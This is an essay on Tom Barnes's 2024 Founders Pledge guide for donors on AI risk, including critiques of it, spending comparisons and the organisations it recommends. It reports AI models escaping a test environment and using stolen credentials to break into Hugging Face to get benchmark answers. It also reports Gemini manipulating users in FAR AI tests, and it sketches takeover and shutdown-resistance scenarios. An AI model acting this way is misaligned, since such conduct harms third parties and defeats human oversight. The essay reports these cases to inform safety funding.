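# Tom Barnes's advice to donors on reducing AI risk

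## Tom Barnes and the case for private giving on AI risk

Tom Barnes is a researcher who advised entrepreneurs on charitable giving at Founders Pledge. In June 2024 the charity published his guide for philanthropists on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), as a condensed version and a 140-page technical report. Barnes argues in it that AI able to transform society may arrive soon, that neither the companies building it nor governments are controlling the dangers, and that private donors should fund work to reduce them.

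Barnes studied philosophy, politics and economics at Warwick, interned at the research organisation Rethink Priorities and joined Founders Pledge in September 2021. In 2024 he went on secondment to the UK government as an expert in AI policy. As of June 2026, his biography on the Founders Pledge website listed no later post. Barnes has also worked part-time as a manager of the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to projects in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good.

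The Founders Forum for Good, a body that helps social entrepreneurs, launched Founders Pledge in 2015. Members make a legally binding commitment to donate part of their personal proceeds when they sell their company shares. The minimum is 2% and the average about 7%, according to the online encyclopedia article *Founders Pledge*. By June 2024 members had pledged over $10 billion and donated more than $950 million, so most of the pledged total was still unsold company stock. The charity's researchers advise members on where to give, and its staff run the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which pools gifts from many donors and lets specialists choose the grants. The fund covers nuclear and biological threats as well as AI, and it granted $1.67 million to ten recipients in 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025).

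A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide harm, whether or not humanity recovers. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Both give reasons to prevent human extinction, but they can differ on how bad a catastrophe is if some people survive. In *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, Barnes (2023) illustrated this with an example that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, comparing a disaster that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. Someone concerned only with catastrophes would see the two as similar, but a longtermist would consider the second far worse, provided the surviving 1% would rebuild. Barnes was objecting, mildly and with much stated uncertainty, to charities that had begun to speak of catastrophic risks instead of longtermism. In the summary of the guide seven months later, he puts the case to donors in terms of catastrophe,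 so a reader who cares mainly about people now alive can follow it too.

The counterfactual impact of a donation is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If another donor was about to fund a charity in full, a gift may change very little at that charity. The other donor is often a large funder, a foundation or adviser that supplies much of a field's money. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the main large funder in AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep AI from doing serious harm.

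### The argument of the 2024 guide

Barnes (2024), in *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the case in steps:

1. General, highly capable AI is likely to arrive within a couple of decades and may arrive within a few years.
2. Such AI will upend the existing order and bring risks that range up to catastrophe.
3. AI companies, with money from big technology firms, are racing to build it without the caution that the stakes demand.
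4. Governments lack the resources and skills to respond, and the big technology firms may capture their regulators.
5. Philanthropists can and must step in.

Barnes then directs donors to four areas of work, from technical safety research to global resilience. When a reader asked how "advanced AI" differed from terms such as artificial general intelligence, Barnes replied that he was "somewhat loose with definitions" and meant roughly "transformative AI". This loose definition makes his forecast of when advanced AI will arrive hard to check. It weakens the rest of his argument less, because that depends only on the systems being powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

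The conclusion does not follow from the earlier steps alone, because companies and governments may be failing at something that donors would fail at too. Barnes has to show both that others have left the work undone and that private money can achieve something.

### How dangerous advanced AI would be

In the technical report, Barnes argues that developers must specify a good objective for a powerful AI system and get the system to adopt it. He says they must do both "on the first try" because a system with the wrong objective would try to disable humans before they could shut it down.

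The AI researcher Matthew Barnett disputed this in June 2024, in the comments on Barnes's forum post announcing the guide. Barnett wrote that the claim is probably false if "first try" means the first general AI system, because existing systems were already fairly general and far too weak to overpower humanity. He argued that since capabilities grow in small, though rapid, steps, developers will get many attempts and can learn from each. If the phrase means that nobody can withdraw AI once it is in wide use, he wrote, the same is true of electricity and the internet. If it means the last system that humans build before losing control, he thought "last try" would be a better name, and developers would have evidence from every earlier system to draw on.

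The earlier attempts help more if failures in weak systems resemble the failures to fear in strong ones. A system that could not win a conflict with its operators has no reason to start one, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of how a successor that could win would behave. Visible failures are more informative, and there was a large one in 2026. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet through a previously unknown vulnerability and used stolen credentials to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark on which OpenAI was testing them. People recovered from the failure and could study it, as Barnett would have expected. But Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own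 tests, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

The incident is also relevant to another of Barnett's doubts. In the technical report, Barnes lists ways a power-seeking AI system might take over: hacking, manipulating people, gaining social influence, siphoning money from financial markets, and developing technologies such as nanotechnology. He writes that it is "not obvious" that such systems would permanently disempower humanity. Barnett replied that a system whose goals differ from human ones need not turn to crime. People also have conflicting goals, he argued, but they mostly pursue them through trade, compromise and the courts because theft and violence usually work less well. Legal institutions could also get better at policing clever agents as AI systems take on roles within them.

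Barnett's reply holds as long as an agent loses more than it gains by breaking the law. A single human nearly always does, since nobody can outfight the police and the courts alone. An AI system that could avoid detection or overpower enforcement might not, and the outcome would then depend on whether institutions keep pace. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems to score well on a test, so even an ordinary goal can lead a model to use unlawful means. But they were pursuing a task that OpenAI had set them, not seeking power for its own sake, which Barnett doubted that models would do unless developers trained them towards it. The prospect of many tries gives donors a reason to fund work on detecting and studying failures, because later attempts improve only if somebody learns from the earlier ones.

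### Whether companies underinvest in safety

Barnes attributes the companies' conduct to negative externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. A chemical company that pollutes a river keeps the profit while the people downstream bear the damage. Similarly, an AI company keeps what it earns from a powerful system while society bears most of the harm, so the company spends less on safety than would be best for everyone. Competition makes this worse because a company that takes more care falls behind. Barnes writes that even well-meaning companies will have fewer and fewer resources for dealing with the harms.

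Barnett thought this argument was wrong. He argued that every technology has externalities, and that if AI could kill everyone, its developers would die too, so a rational developer who knew all the facts would have no clear incentive to race. He thought the main risk came from ignorance, because nobody can easily predict the long-term effects of using AI widely. Governments can correct an externality with a tax or regulation, but ignorance calls for research into how AI will develop and affect the world. Barnes did not reply. His only comment in the discussion, about definitions, came two days before Barnett's comments and was still his latest forum comment as of April 2026.

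The best answer to Barnett begins with how little of the loss a company bears, even when its own staff would die. US policymakers value a statistical life at around $10 million, according to the economics literature cited in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* by the pseudonymous forum writer Impatient_Longtermist (2025). (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) Suppose that a company of 5,000 people can earn an extra $1 billion by skipping a safety step, and that skipping it adds one chance in a thousand of human extinction. The added risk costs the company's own people 5,000 × $10 million × 0.001, or $50 million, so they would still gain after counting their own deaths in full, and better information would not change that. For the 340 million people of the United States alone, the same risk costs $3.4 trillion.

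Competition also discourages any one company from stopping. If a less careful rival carries on, the company that stops gives up its profit and its say in how the technology turns out, yet faces nearly the same risk as before. Every company may therefore keep racing even if it would prefer that they all slow down.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described a similar position in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately across the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Nolan gives the experts' explanation that no single company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk falling behind less cautious rivals.

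Ignorance explains some of these signatories' predicament, but probably not all of it, since few people know more about advanced AI. They worry about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand, which is an acute form of Barnett's knowledge problem. It is also unclear from the statement what companies would do if the tools existed. Signing requires little, and the signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option to pause, not an actual pause.

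Other reporting from that month fits Barnes's description of the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that companies were weakening their earlier commitments. The assessment is not a neutral audit, because it came from an institute that has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk, with a panel of researchers who share its concerns.

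### Whether governments can fill the gap

Barnes's low opinion of government readiness rests partly on his secondment. His main lesson from it, according to Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, was that serious dangers from AI are close and governments are unready for them. This is his employer's one-sentence account of what he saw in one government, early in 2024.

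A separate forum comment by Barnes offers one reason the weakness might last. Writing about using AI to improve decisions inside institutions, he said it is very hard to establish even basic good habits at the top of organisations, such as putting probabilities on statements that are easy to forecast. He saw the main bottleneck as political and bureaucratic. If he is right, extra staff and better tools will achieve little in a ministry whose leaders have no reason to use them, and a donor who wants to improve government has to consider officials' incentives as well as their budgets.

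In the two months before the July 2026 statement, the Trump administration restricted some advanced models and released others selectively. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A government that does this to two leading developers does not look captured by them, at least for now. But Nolan describes the policy as chaotic, with few rules and little transparency, and officials can be late to learn what companies have built. Hashim's newsletter *The best AI bill yet may not get far* includes a remark by Dave Kasten that Anthropic had released its Mythos model internally about a month before the US government knew of it. In 2024 Founders Pledge complained that governments had failed to act decisively. Two years later the US government was acting, but donors can still pay for expertise that would help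 it settle on rules and get timely information.

### Spending on safety and spending on capabilities

Barnes has also compared how much the world spends on AI capabilities, meaning the power of the systems, with how much it spends on safety. *Tom Barnes on How to Build a Resilient World*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview from September 2024, opened with this comparison. The episode's published description includes the comparison but no figure, and other people's estimates differ widely.

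The Centre for Effective Altruism put total spending on AI safety at about $9 million in 2017, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. Impatient_Longtermist gives a worldwide figure of just over $100 million for 2024, but *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety*, another forum post, estimates roughly $1–2 billion a year for the United States alone. The last two figures almost certainly cover different kinds of spending. A total that covers only grants to non-profit organisations, for instance, leaves out AI companies' own safety teams.

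The ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending depends heavily on how safety spending is counted. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts it at 2,000 to 1, according to Shortform's *AI Expert Warns*, a summary of an April 2026 podcast in which another guest cited him. If safety spending is $100 million, that ratio implies $200 billion for capabilities. With the higher count of $1–2 billion for safety, the same $200 billion gives a ratio of between 100 and 200 to 1. Capabilities spending far exceeds safety spending either way, but a donor should not rely on any particular number.

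The Stanford economist Charles Jones has asked how much spending on AI risk would be enough. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. According to Impatient_Longtermist's summary of his work, if AI poses at least that much risk over the next decade, the United States should spend 1–8% of its national income on reducing it every year. Impatient_Longtermist converts this to between $290 billion and $1.5 trillion, though 8% would be nearer $2.3 trillion. The result does not depend on longtermism. Jones (2025) stresses that even a selfish person who gives no weight to future generations would want more spending than there is now.

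Jones's benchmark is one that governments use, but donors can save lives for less. A reader of the summary pointed out that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, some 2,000 times less than $10 million. Donors need to know how much the next dollar would reduce the risk, and a spending ratio doesn't measure that.

In a simple model, the benefit of safety work grows with the logarithm of the money spent on it, so spending *S* brings a total benefit of *k* log *S* and the next dollar adds *k*/*S*. That dollar is therefore more valuable in a neglected field, and does fifteen times as much when $100 million is already being spent as when the total is $1.5 billion. But *k*, which represents how far money can reduce the risk at all, may be tiny. Spending on capabilities is not in the formula and matters only indirectly, by raising the danger or shortening the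 time left to deal with it. *S* also differs between kinds of safety work. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* observes that many donors try to prevent the release of unsafe AI, while fewer pay for defences that would help after a release.

Money can also do harm, which in the model means a negative *k*. In the discussion of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, one commenter feared that spending $100 billion a year might leave the world worse off than spending nothing, and noted how many people in the field accuse one another of making the risk worse. An entrepreneur's gift would be far smaller, but a small grant can backfire too, for example if research meant to make AI safer also makes it more powerful. Barnes knew of this difficulty in October 2023, eight months before the guide, when he listed ten projects on how to set priorities within AI risk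 that he hoped somebody would take on. One concerned the correlation between safety and capabilities, and another was to find out where the existing money goes.

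## How to compare causes and organisations

Money given to reduce AI risk could instead pay for malaria nets or better treatment of farmed animals, so a donor has to choose a cause before choosing an organisation. Barnes discussed that choice in his 2023 forum post on longtermism.

### Whether AI risk is the best cause for people alive today

Barnes guessed that a donor who counts only the people and animals now alive would probably not do more good by reducing catastrophic risk than by helping them directly. He thought that relieving the suffering of farmed animals was likely to add more welfare than trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, which he called "pretty intractable". He admitted that he had not done the calculations.

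He also thought it was probably wrong to win people over with one reason while acting on another and keeping quiet about it. He guessed that the charities dropping the language of longtermism, including Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, were doing so almost entirely for public relations. He worried, too, about what recruits would do if the case for work on catastrophes depended on longtermism and longtermism turned out to be false. People who had learned to compare causes impartially would move to a better cause, but those who had gone straight into work on catastrophes might not.

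Vanessa, a technical AI safety researcher who is not a longtermist, replied that the new language brought in people who sincerely held the reasons expressed in it. Barnes asked whether an impartial donor with almost no belief in longtermism would do more good by giving to AI safety than to animals or global health. Vanessa said yes, and added that donors who care about only one group also have a reason to give, since a catastrophe that killed most people would kill most of that group. That is a reason to give, but it doesn't show that AI safety is their best option, because the same money might help their group more elsewhere.

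Ian David Moss of the Effective Institutions Project came closest to offering a calculation. For donors willing to act on expected value (the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities), the project's rough estimates favoured preventing catastrophes, even counting only the next ten years. However, the estimates left out animals, the alternative Barnes thought strongest. Moss also thought people had misremembered what GiveWell found. GiveWell picked global health from among causes with strong evidence, which leaves open whether something less certain does more good on average. Moss's employer also works on AI risk, and Barnes's guide went on to recommend it.

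Ryan Greenblatt argued, more speculatively, that advanced technology might make the lives of people alive today over a thousand times better, for instance by making them immortal, so surviving until then matters more than almost anything else a donor could give them. But he conceded that for someone who values only experiences fairly continuous with today's, speeding up AI might plausibly be better than reducing its risks. Two donors who both care about people alive today could therefore follow his argument to opposite policies.

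Michael Townsend and Claire Zabel both disputed the charge about public relations. Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, said the charity wanted a category that donors with different values could support for different reasons, and that it would still include recommendations that make sense only to longtermists. Zabel, of Open Philanthropy, had drafted her own argument for the change in summer 2022. She thought that people doing outreach often cared mainly about AI or catastrophic risk already, but kept using a word that described their interest poorly. She came to favour the new term more as she grew more convinced that advanced AI would come soon. She agreed with some of the drawbacks Barnes had listed.

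These replies largely answer the charge of insincerity, but they do not settle whether his guess about cost-effectiveness was right. In the guide's summary, Barnes does not rank AI against other causes, so he could consistently recommend the work to donors of any outlook while thinking that some of them had better options. A donor who gives no weight to the distant future should still know that Barnes had recently guessed that other causes would serve that outlook at least as well.

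### What a life costs

An invented example shows how much depends on the guesses. Suppose that $1 million buys a 1% chance of success, and that success cuts the probability of a catastrophe killing all 8 billion people by 0.01 percentage points. The expected number of lives saved is

0.01 × 0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,

which comes to $125 a life. If both guesses are ten times too high, the same $1 million saves 80 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. The figure of about $5,000 a life for GiveWell's recommended charities falls between the two. AI safety wins by a factor of 40 on the first pair of guesses and loses by a factor of 2.5 on the second.

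At $5,000 a life, $1 million saves 200 people. To match that, $1 million given to AI safety has to lower the chance of the catastrophe by one in 40 million. Nobody can measure a change that small. Researchers can test malaria nets by comparing deaths in villages with and without them, but they have only one world in which to study AI risk, and it would look the same whether the risk of catastrophe had been 5% or 4.99%. Donors also have to subtract the chance of doing harm from the 1% chance of success.

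Donors who choose global health are still guessing that the effect on AI risk is smaller than one in 40 million, unless they have another reason to prefer well-tested projects. A longtermist would also count future generations, which makes AI safety look far cheaper. A donor who cares about animals needs a way to compare a hen's suffering with a human life, which the calculation doesn't provide.

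Barnes has preferred uncertain projects to well-tested ones. In *EA Infrastructure Fund Ask Us Anything (January 2024)*, Barnes, Linch and calebp (2024) took questions about the fund, which they helped to run. In one answer, Barnes wrote that GiveWell looks for health projects in poorer countries with a high probability of success and results that people can check fairly soon. He nevertheless thought that the fund's average grant probably did more good than a typical GiveWell grant, and that animal welfare and the long-term future offered even greater opportunities. He called this a personal view that depended on a very large number of assumptions.

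### Four areas and four organisations

A donor who has settled on AI faces the same difficulty in choosing what to fund within it. Barnes's 2023 list of projects for others to take on also included how to divide resources between technical safety and governance, and which countries and threats to put first. The guide names four areas without ranking them in its summary, and Founders Pledge recommended one organisation for each: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience for global resilience, the Institute for Law and AI for government capacity, the Effective Institutions Project for coordination between major players, and FAR AI for technical safety research.

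FAR AI has the clearest result since then. It studies how to make AI systems resist errors and attacks, how to align them with human values and how to test them. Founders Pledge's recommendation, *FAR AI*, cited the organisation's influence on research at major AI companies and its meetings between Western and Chinese scientists. FAR AI's researchers had also found weaknesses in superhuman Go programs and probed GPT-4 for flaws.

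FAR AI later built a test of whether models will try to talk people into harmful beliefs. Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when someone made it directly. After FAR AI told Google, the company built its own tests for manipulation, and Gemini's compliance on those topics fell by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). Founders Pledge was funding FAR AI when it published this account, so it is not a neutral judge. But the chain from the test to the change in the model is short enough for others to check. It is much less clear how far the change lowers the risk of a catastrophe, since Gemini might still manipulate people on topics that nobody tested.

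FAR AI now calls itself a security organisation, and says on its website (*FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*) that it aims to close the gap between safety research and its use in practice. The Gemini case fits that goal well.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a British think tank that advises the government on extreme risks from AI and biology, and on how the state manages risk in general. Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* recommends it mainly because Britain has unusual influence over AI policy and CLTR had already helped change what the government does. The Ministry of Defence adopted many of its suggestions for an AI strategy, and officials lengthened the period covered by the national risk assessment from two years to five. Both changes came before the guide. The longer assessment period is a definite change in practice, but an outsider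 cannot easily tell how much CLTR contributed to it.

In September 2025 CLTR published a report on how prepared Britain is for security incidents involving AI. Whittaker summarised it for the law firm Burges Salmon in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. CLTR has also set up a newsroom that has placed stories in the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian* and other outlets. A donor would still want to know whether ministries prepared any better as a result of this work. Founders Pledge reports that political support for Britain's AI safety institutions has weakened, which makes the first reason for the recommendation less secure but may make CLTR's work more urgent.

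The case for the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) rests on its legal expertise. Its lawyers study new ways of regulating AI, advise legislators on drafting and train others to do the same. Founders Pledge's *Institute for Law and AI (LawAI)* argues that lawmakers need this help to write clear rules that can survive a challenge in court, and notes that people LawAI trained have moved into influential policy jobs. Founders Pledge also includes LawAI in its *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, which shows that the charity backed its recommendation with money but does not show whether any law improved as a result. A provision that LawAI drafted and a court later upheld would be stronger evidence.

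Success is hardest to define for the Effective Institutions Project. It tries to connect rival camps in the AI debate, puts AI companies in touch with safety researchers, commissions reports on bodies such as the US National Security Council, and advises funders. Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance* calls it, to the best of the charity's knowledge, the only organisation trying to bring large mainstream donors into this work and get the existing camps of funders talking. The project had run a workshop for funders who planned to give out hundreds of millions of dollars in 2024. If the workshop moved even 1% of $200 million to better uses, it redirected $2 million. But attendance does not show that anyone changed a grant. To establish that, the funders would have to say what they had planned before the workshop.

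### Measures that help when prevention fails

In the guide, Founders Pledge recommended work that still helps after efforts to prevent a threat have failed. One example is a contingency plan for an AI system that turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, like the plans governments make for pandemics. Another is a shutdown mechanism, the equipment and procedures for switching such a system off quickly.

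A later article by Founders Pledge compares this to fire safety, where a building needs alarms, extinguishers and an escape plan as well as rules to stop fires from starting. The article describes three layers of defence for AI. Prevention makes it less likely that anyone deploys a dangerous system. Response stops the damage from spreading worldwide, and resilience stops a worldwide catastrophe from permanently destroying humanity's prospects. The chance of the worst outcome is the product of each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. With invented chances of 10%, 50% and 40%, the result is 2%, and halving any one of them brings it down to 1%. A donor should therefore fund whichever halving costs least.

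Founders Pledge expects the later layers to be cheaper to improve. Fewer donors fund them, competition makes prevention steadily harder, and governments can build on what they already know about handling crises. Many of the measures would also help in a pandemic or a nuclear crisis. The article also suggests training officials to resist blackmail, keeping AI away from nuclear weapons, and guaranteeing a misaligned system some resources so that it has less to gain from seizing power. Barnett's argument that trade is usually more profitable than crime supports the last suggestion.

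A response worked in 2026, when Hugging Face contained the OpenAI models that had escaped from their test environment. A more capable system might be harder to contain. If Barnes is right that such a system would act against humans first, a shutdown mechanism would fail in the case that worries him most. It would help more against weaker systems, or against strong ones that people catch early, so its value depends heavily on detection. Founders Pledge granted $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, partly to study how the US government could spot early warning signs and respond to them.

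Stopping a worldwide catastrophe from becoming permanent appeals mainly to longtermists, because many people alive today may already be dead by then. Shutdown mechanisms and early warnings can help earlier, so they also suit donors who care only about people alive today.

### How a donor could tell whether a choice was good

In January 2024 Barnes, answering questions with his colleagues, said that the EA Infrastructure Fund had no process for evaluating its past grants. He considered this a problem and wanted to fix it in the longer term. The fund had made 347 grants worth $13.4 million in 2022 and the first half of 2023. These were not mainly for AI safety, but like AI safety grants they take a long time to show results, and there is little evidence for them.

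Barnes described some informal checks. Recipients filled in a short form on their results after six months. When recipients asked for more money, managers compared what those recipients had done with what they had first promised. Barnes also read some proposals without looking at the price, wrote down what he would be willing to pay for such a project, and then checked what it cost. This last method tests the funding decision by keeping the requested sum from influencing it, but does not measure the project's outcome. The other two checks depend on recipients' own reports, and the comparison with earlier promises covers only those who apply again.

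It is hard to learn from results when a funder expects most grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal. Suppose each good grant has a 5% chance of a major success. A donor who backs four such organisations has an 81% chance of seeing no major success, so four disappointments would be only weak evidence that the donor chose badly. With 347 grants, the fund would expect about 17 successes, or about 9 if the true rate were half as high, so it could learn something about its judgement if somebody could recognise a success. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, wavered on whether it backed too many weak projects, because some that had barely qualified later did surprisingly well.

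A donor with four grants has to judge them by intermediate results. Before giving, the donor can write down what the organisation should have changed within a year or two, how likely that is, and how likely it would be without the gift. FAR AI's work with Google would do well on this test, because the change was specific and followed from FAR AI's disclosure. A run of good results would show that the organisation can do what it promises, but not whether those results lower the risk of catastrophe.

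### What Founders Pledge funded in 2026

Founders Pledge announced five AI grants for the first half of 2026, worth about $1.16 million, including $200,000 that its community gave directly. Sammy Martin, a researcher who joined in 2025, wrote the announcement, so it is evidence of the charity's thinking, not Barnes's.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | $500,000 | Tests of manipulation by AI, for the EU AI Office |
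| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 organisations in AI policy and biosecurity |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | Measures of manipulation, for the EU AI Office |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and press work to defend British AI safety institutions |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard for comparing test results |

Two of the four organisations from 2024 appear again. About two thirds of the money went to testing AI models, mostly to help regulators, which combines the guide's areas of government capacity and technical research. Founders Pledge gives timing as the reason. The EU AI Office, which oversees the most capable models under the EU's AI Act, was due to gain enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 but lacked the capacity to test for manipulation, so help before that date was probably worth more than the same help a year later.

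The guide was concerned with coordination between major global players, but the term has come to mean something different. In December 2024 the charity began work with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on AI competition between the United States and China. It arranged $300,000 for this work from its fund and other donors, according to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*. Future Matters instead coordinates organisations that already work on these risks. When Anthropic released its Mythos model, dozens of them had prepared separate responses, and some contradicted one another in public. Better coordination among these organisations could prevent that, though it does little directly to bring rival governments or companies to an agreement.

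None of the five grants pays for shutdown mechanisms or plans for an AI emergency, although Founders Pledge had argued that donors neglect both. Six months of grants from one fund is too little to show that the charity has changed its mind, and the August deadline was a good reason to put testing first. Still, the money went mainly to finding dangers before they cause harm, which is closer to prevention than to resilience.

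Some of these grants will be easier to judge than others. Founders Pledge reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has already adopted the EvalEval Coalition's format for recording test results. A donor can also ask the EU AI Office whether it uses the tests from FAR AI and Apart Research. But if Britain keeps its AI Security Institute, many people besides CLTR will have contributed, and nobody will be able to say with confidence how much difference the $100,000 made.

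## When a smaller donor adds to what large funders give

Barnes says donors can act on the guide by giving to one of the four recommended organisations or to Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. His announcement of the guide for Founders Pledge offers the same two options to donors of every size. In it, he argues that philanthropists must step in where companies and governments fall short. A donor with $5,000 also has to ask what other philanthropists have left undone. Barnes doesn't discuss how a large funder might react to a smaller gift, either in the announcement or in his comment beneath it. Other people have argued about that since at least 2021, and his advice has to be tested against what they found.

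### How one gift displaces another

Displacement happens when one donor's gift leads another donor to give less to the same recipient and spend the money elsewhere. Suppose someone gives $100,000 to a research group, and there is a 70% chance that a large funder would otherwise have covered the same costs. In the other 30% of cases, the group gets money it would have lacked, which is worth $30,000 on average. In the 70%, the large funder spends its $100,000 on something else. If that does 80% as much good per dollar, it adds 0.7 × 0.8 × $100,000, or $56,000. The gift is therefore worth $86,000 of direct funding for the group.

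In general, a gift of *G* is worth *G* × [1 − *p*(1 − *r*)], where *p* is the probability of displacement and *r* is how much good the freed money does relative to the original use. In this example *r* matters more than *p*, although donors tend to worry about *p*. If displacement were certain, the gift would still be worth $80,000. With *p* unchanged, if the freed money did only 40% as much good, the value would fall to $58,000. If the freed money were never spent, the gift would be worth $30,000, and each ten-percentage-point increase in *p* would reduce that by $10,000.

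The value of *r* also depends on what the donor cares about. Coefficient Giving funds global health and farm animal welfare as well as AI safety. A donor who cares only about AI should place very little value on freed money that is spent on malaria nets. However, a funder with a separate budget for each cause would probably still spend the freed money on AI.

A group may have no large funder because the funders turned it down for good reason, so the lack of one isn't enough reason to choose it. If such a group does half as much good per dollar as the first one, $100,000 given to it does as much good as $50,000 of funding for the first group, even if the gift displaces no other funding. The donor would have done more good with the gift that was 70% likely to displace someone else's.

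### The 2021 argument about small donors

Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours argued that small gifts still did good, even though donors had committed roughly $50 billion to effective altruism by 2021. Open Philanthropy had recently given $11 million to a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley. Todd reasoned that another $1,000 would either expand the centre's budget or free $1,000 of Open Philanthropy's money for a similar purpose. Either way, a small donor would do about as much good per dollar as Open Philanthropy did with its last grants, and could rely on its research for free.

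A critic answered with a "red team" post, an attempt to find the weak points in Todd's case. The critic assumed by default that large funders had already paid for anything very good. The post asked why anyone should think a project was good if Open Philanthropy had not funded it, or why it would need more money if Open Philanthropy had. The critic also doubted that large funders would spend the money freed up. A funder with a fixed annual budget would spend it, but one that pays for everything its staff have time to assess would have more left in the bank. Todd himself had estimated that the movement was giving away only about 1% of its capital a year.

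Todd replied that large funders lower their standards as more money comes in, even if that takes years. Suppose the first $1 billion spent on a problem buys 1,000 units of good per dollar, the next $10 billion buys 100 per dollar, and the next $100 billion buys 10. If existing donors have $10 billion, their last dollar buys 100 units. A newcomer with $1 million would get the same rate and hardly change it for anyone else. A newcomer with another $10 billion would spend $1 billion at 100 units per dollar and $9 billion at 10, for an average of 19, and the next dollar from any donor would then buy only 10.

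Another reader thought the decline could be much steeper in research, where most of the money goes on salaries. Once a group has hired everyone worth hiring, extra money may buy very little. Todd thought an organisation could nearly always use 1% more.

Open Philanthropy's later experience supports parts of both arguments. Its grants for technical AI safety rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, and one of its staff judged that each dollar still did about as much good, which counts against a steep decline. But grants grew roughly in line with the number of staff, so the limit had been time to assess projects, as the critic suspected. A small gift in 2024 that saved Open Philanthropy money might therefore not have led to another grant that year.

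The $50 billion turned out to be unreliable. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had pledged about $24 billion of it. When FTX collapsed in 2022, charities lost grants they had counted on and some had to return money, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). Todd had listed insurance against the loss of a large donor as one benefit of having small ones.

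### Gaps that a large funder leaves

Most of the money that Coefficient Giving directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In early 2025, Todd estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that Good Ventures supplied over half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety. The foundation had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether digital minds can suffer, outreach to secondary schools, and organisations linked to the rationality community, such as the forum LessWrong. Todd guessed that groups in these areas had access to only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and thought they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as other groups to get funded.

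Todd had seen the applications as an adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants in the same field. The fund had planned to give $5–15 million in that round. It gave more than $19 million and still left funding gaps.

Coefficient Giving similarly estimates, in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), that it can typically point outside donors to grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures makes. It was advertising its advice to people who give at least $250,000 a year, so it had a reason to make the opportunities sound good. Still, the claim is unflattering to Good Ventures, its main client, and Todd's figure is close to it. Both figures are grantmakers' judgements about what projects will achieve, and no measured results support them.

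Todd counted more than twenty think tanks outside the United States that did not want to seem under American influence, and he named the Centre for Long-Term Resilience among the groups that local donors might support. A British donor, unlike a Californian foundation, can therefore fund the Centre without making it seem under American influence. Todd also thought Good Ventures was probably giving too little to technical groups such as FAR AI, partly because it had struggled to hire people to assess them. Two of Barnes's four recommendations therefore had a plausible funding gap six months after his guide.

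Many groups want less than half of their money to come from any one source. If Good Ventures will match but not exceed what others give, a dollar from another donor brings in about one more dollar from Good Ventures. This is the reverse of displacement, although Good Ventures still takes the matching dollar from some other grant.

Todd thought a large funder could also easily miss new organisations that need less than $250,000, grants to individuals, and anything urgent. By 2026 good projects were often waiting three to six months for a decision. A donor who already knows and trusts a researcher can, within a week, pay for a few months of their work, and a large funder can take over if it goes well. Coefficient Giving admits it was slow to notice that progress in AI had made technical safety work more productive, and says it was glad the independent AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had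 been funding some of that work in the meantime.

When four of five funders decline a project, the one that accepts it may have seen something the others missed, but may also have made the largest mistake. A manager at EA Funds, which makes many small grants, doubted that a wider range of decision-makers would find better projects and thought it would mostly lower the standard. A donor's best protection is to know why the others declined. Their reason may have little to do with quality, for example if the group is too political for a foundation, but a refusal because the research looked weak is strong evidence against the project.

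### Political advocacy

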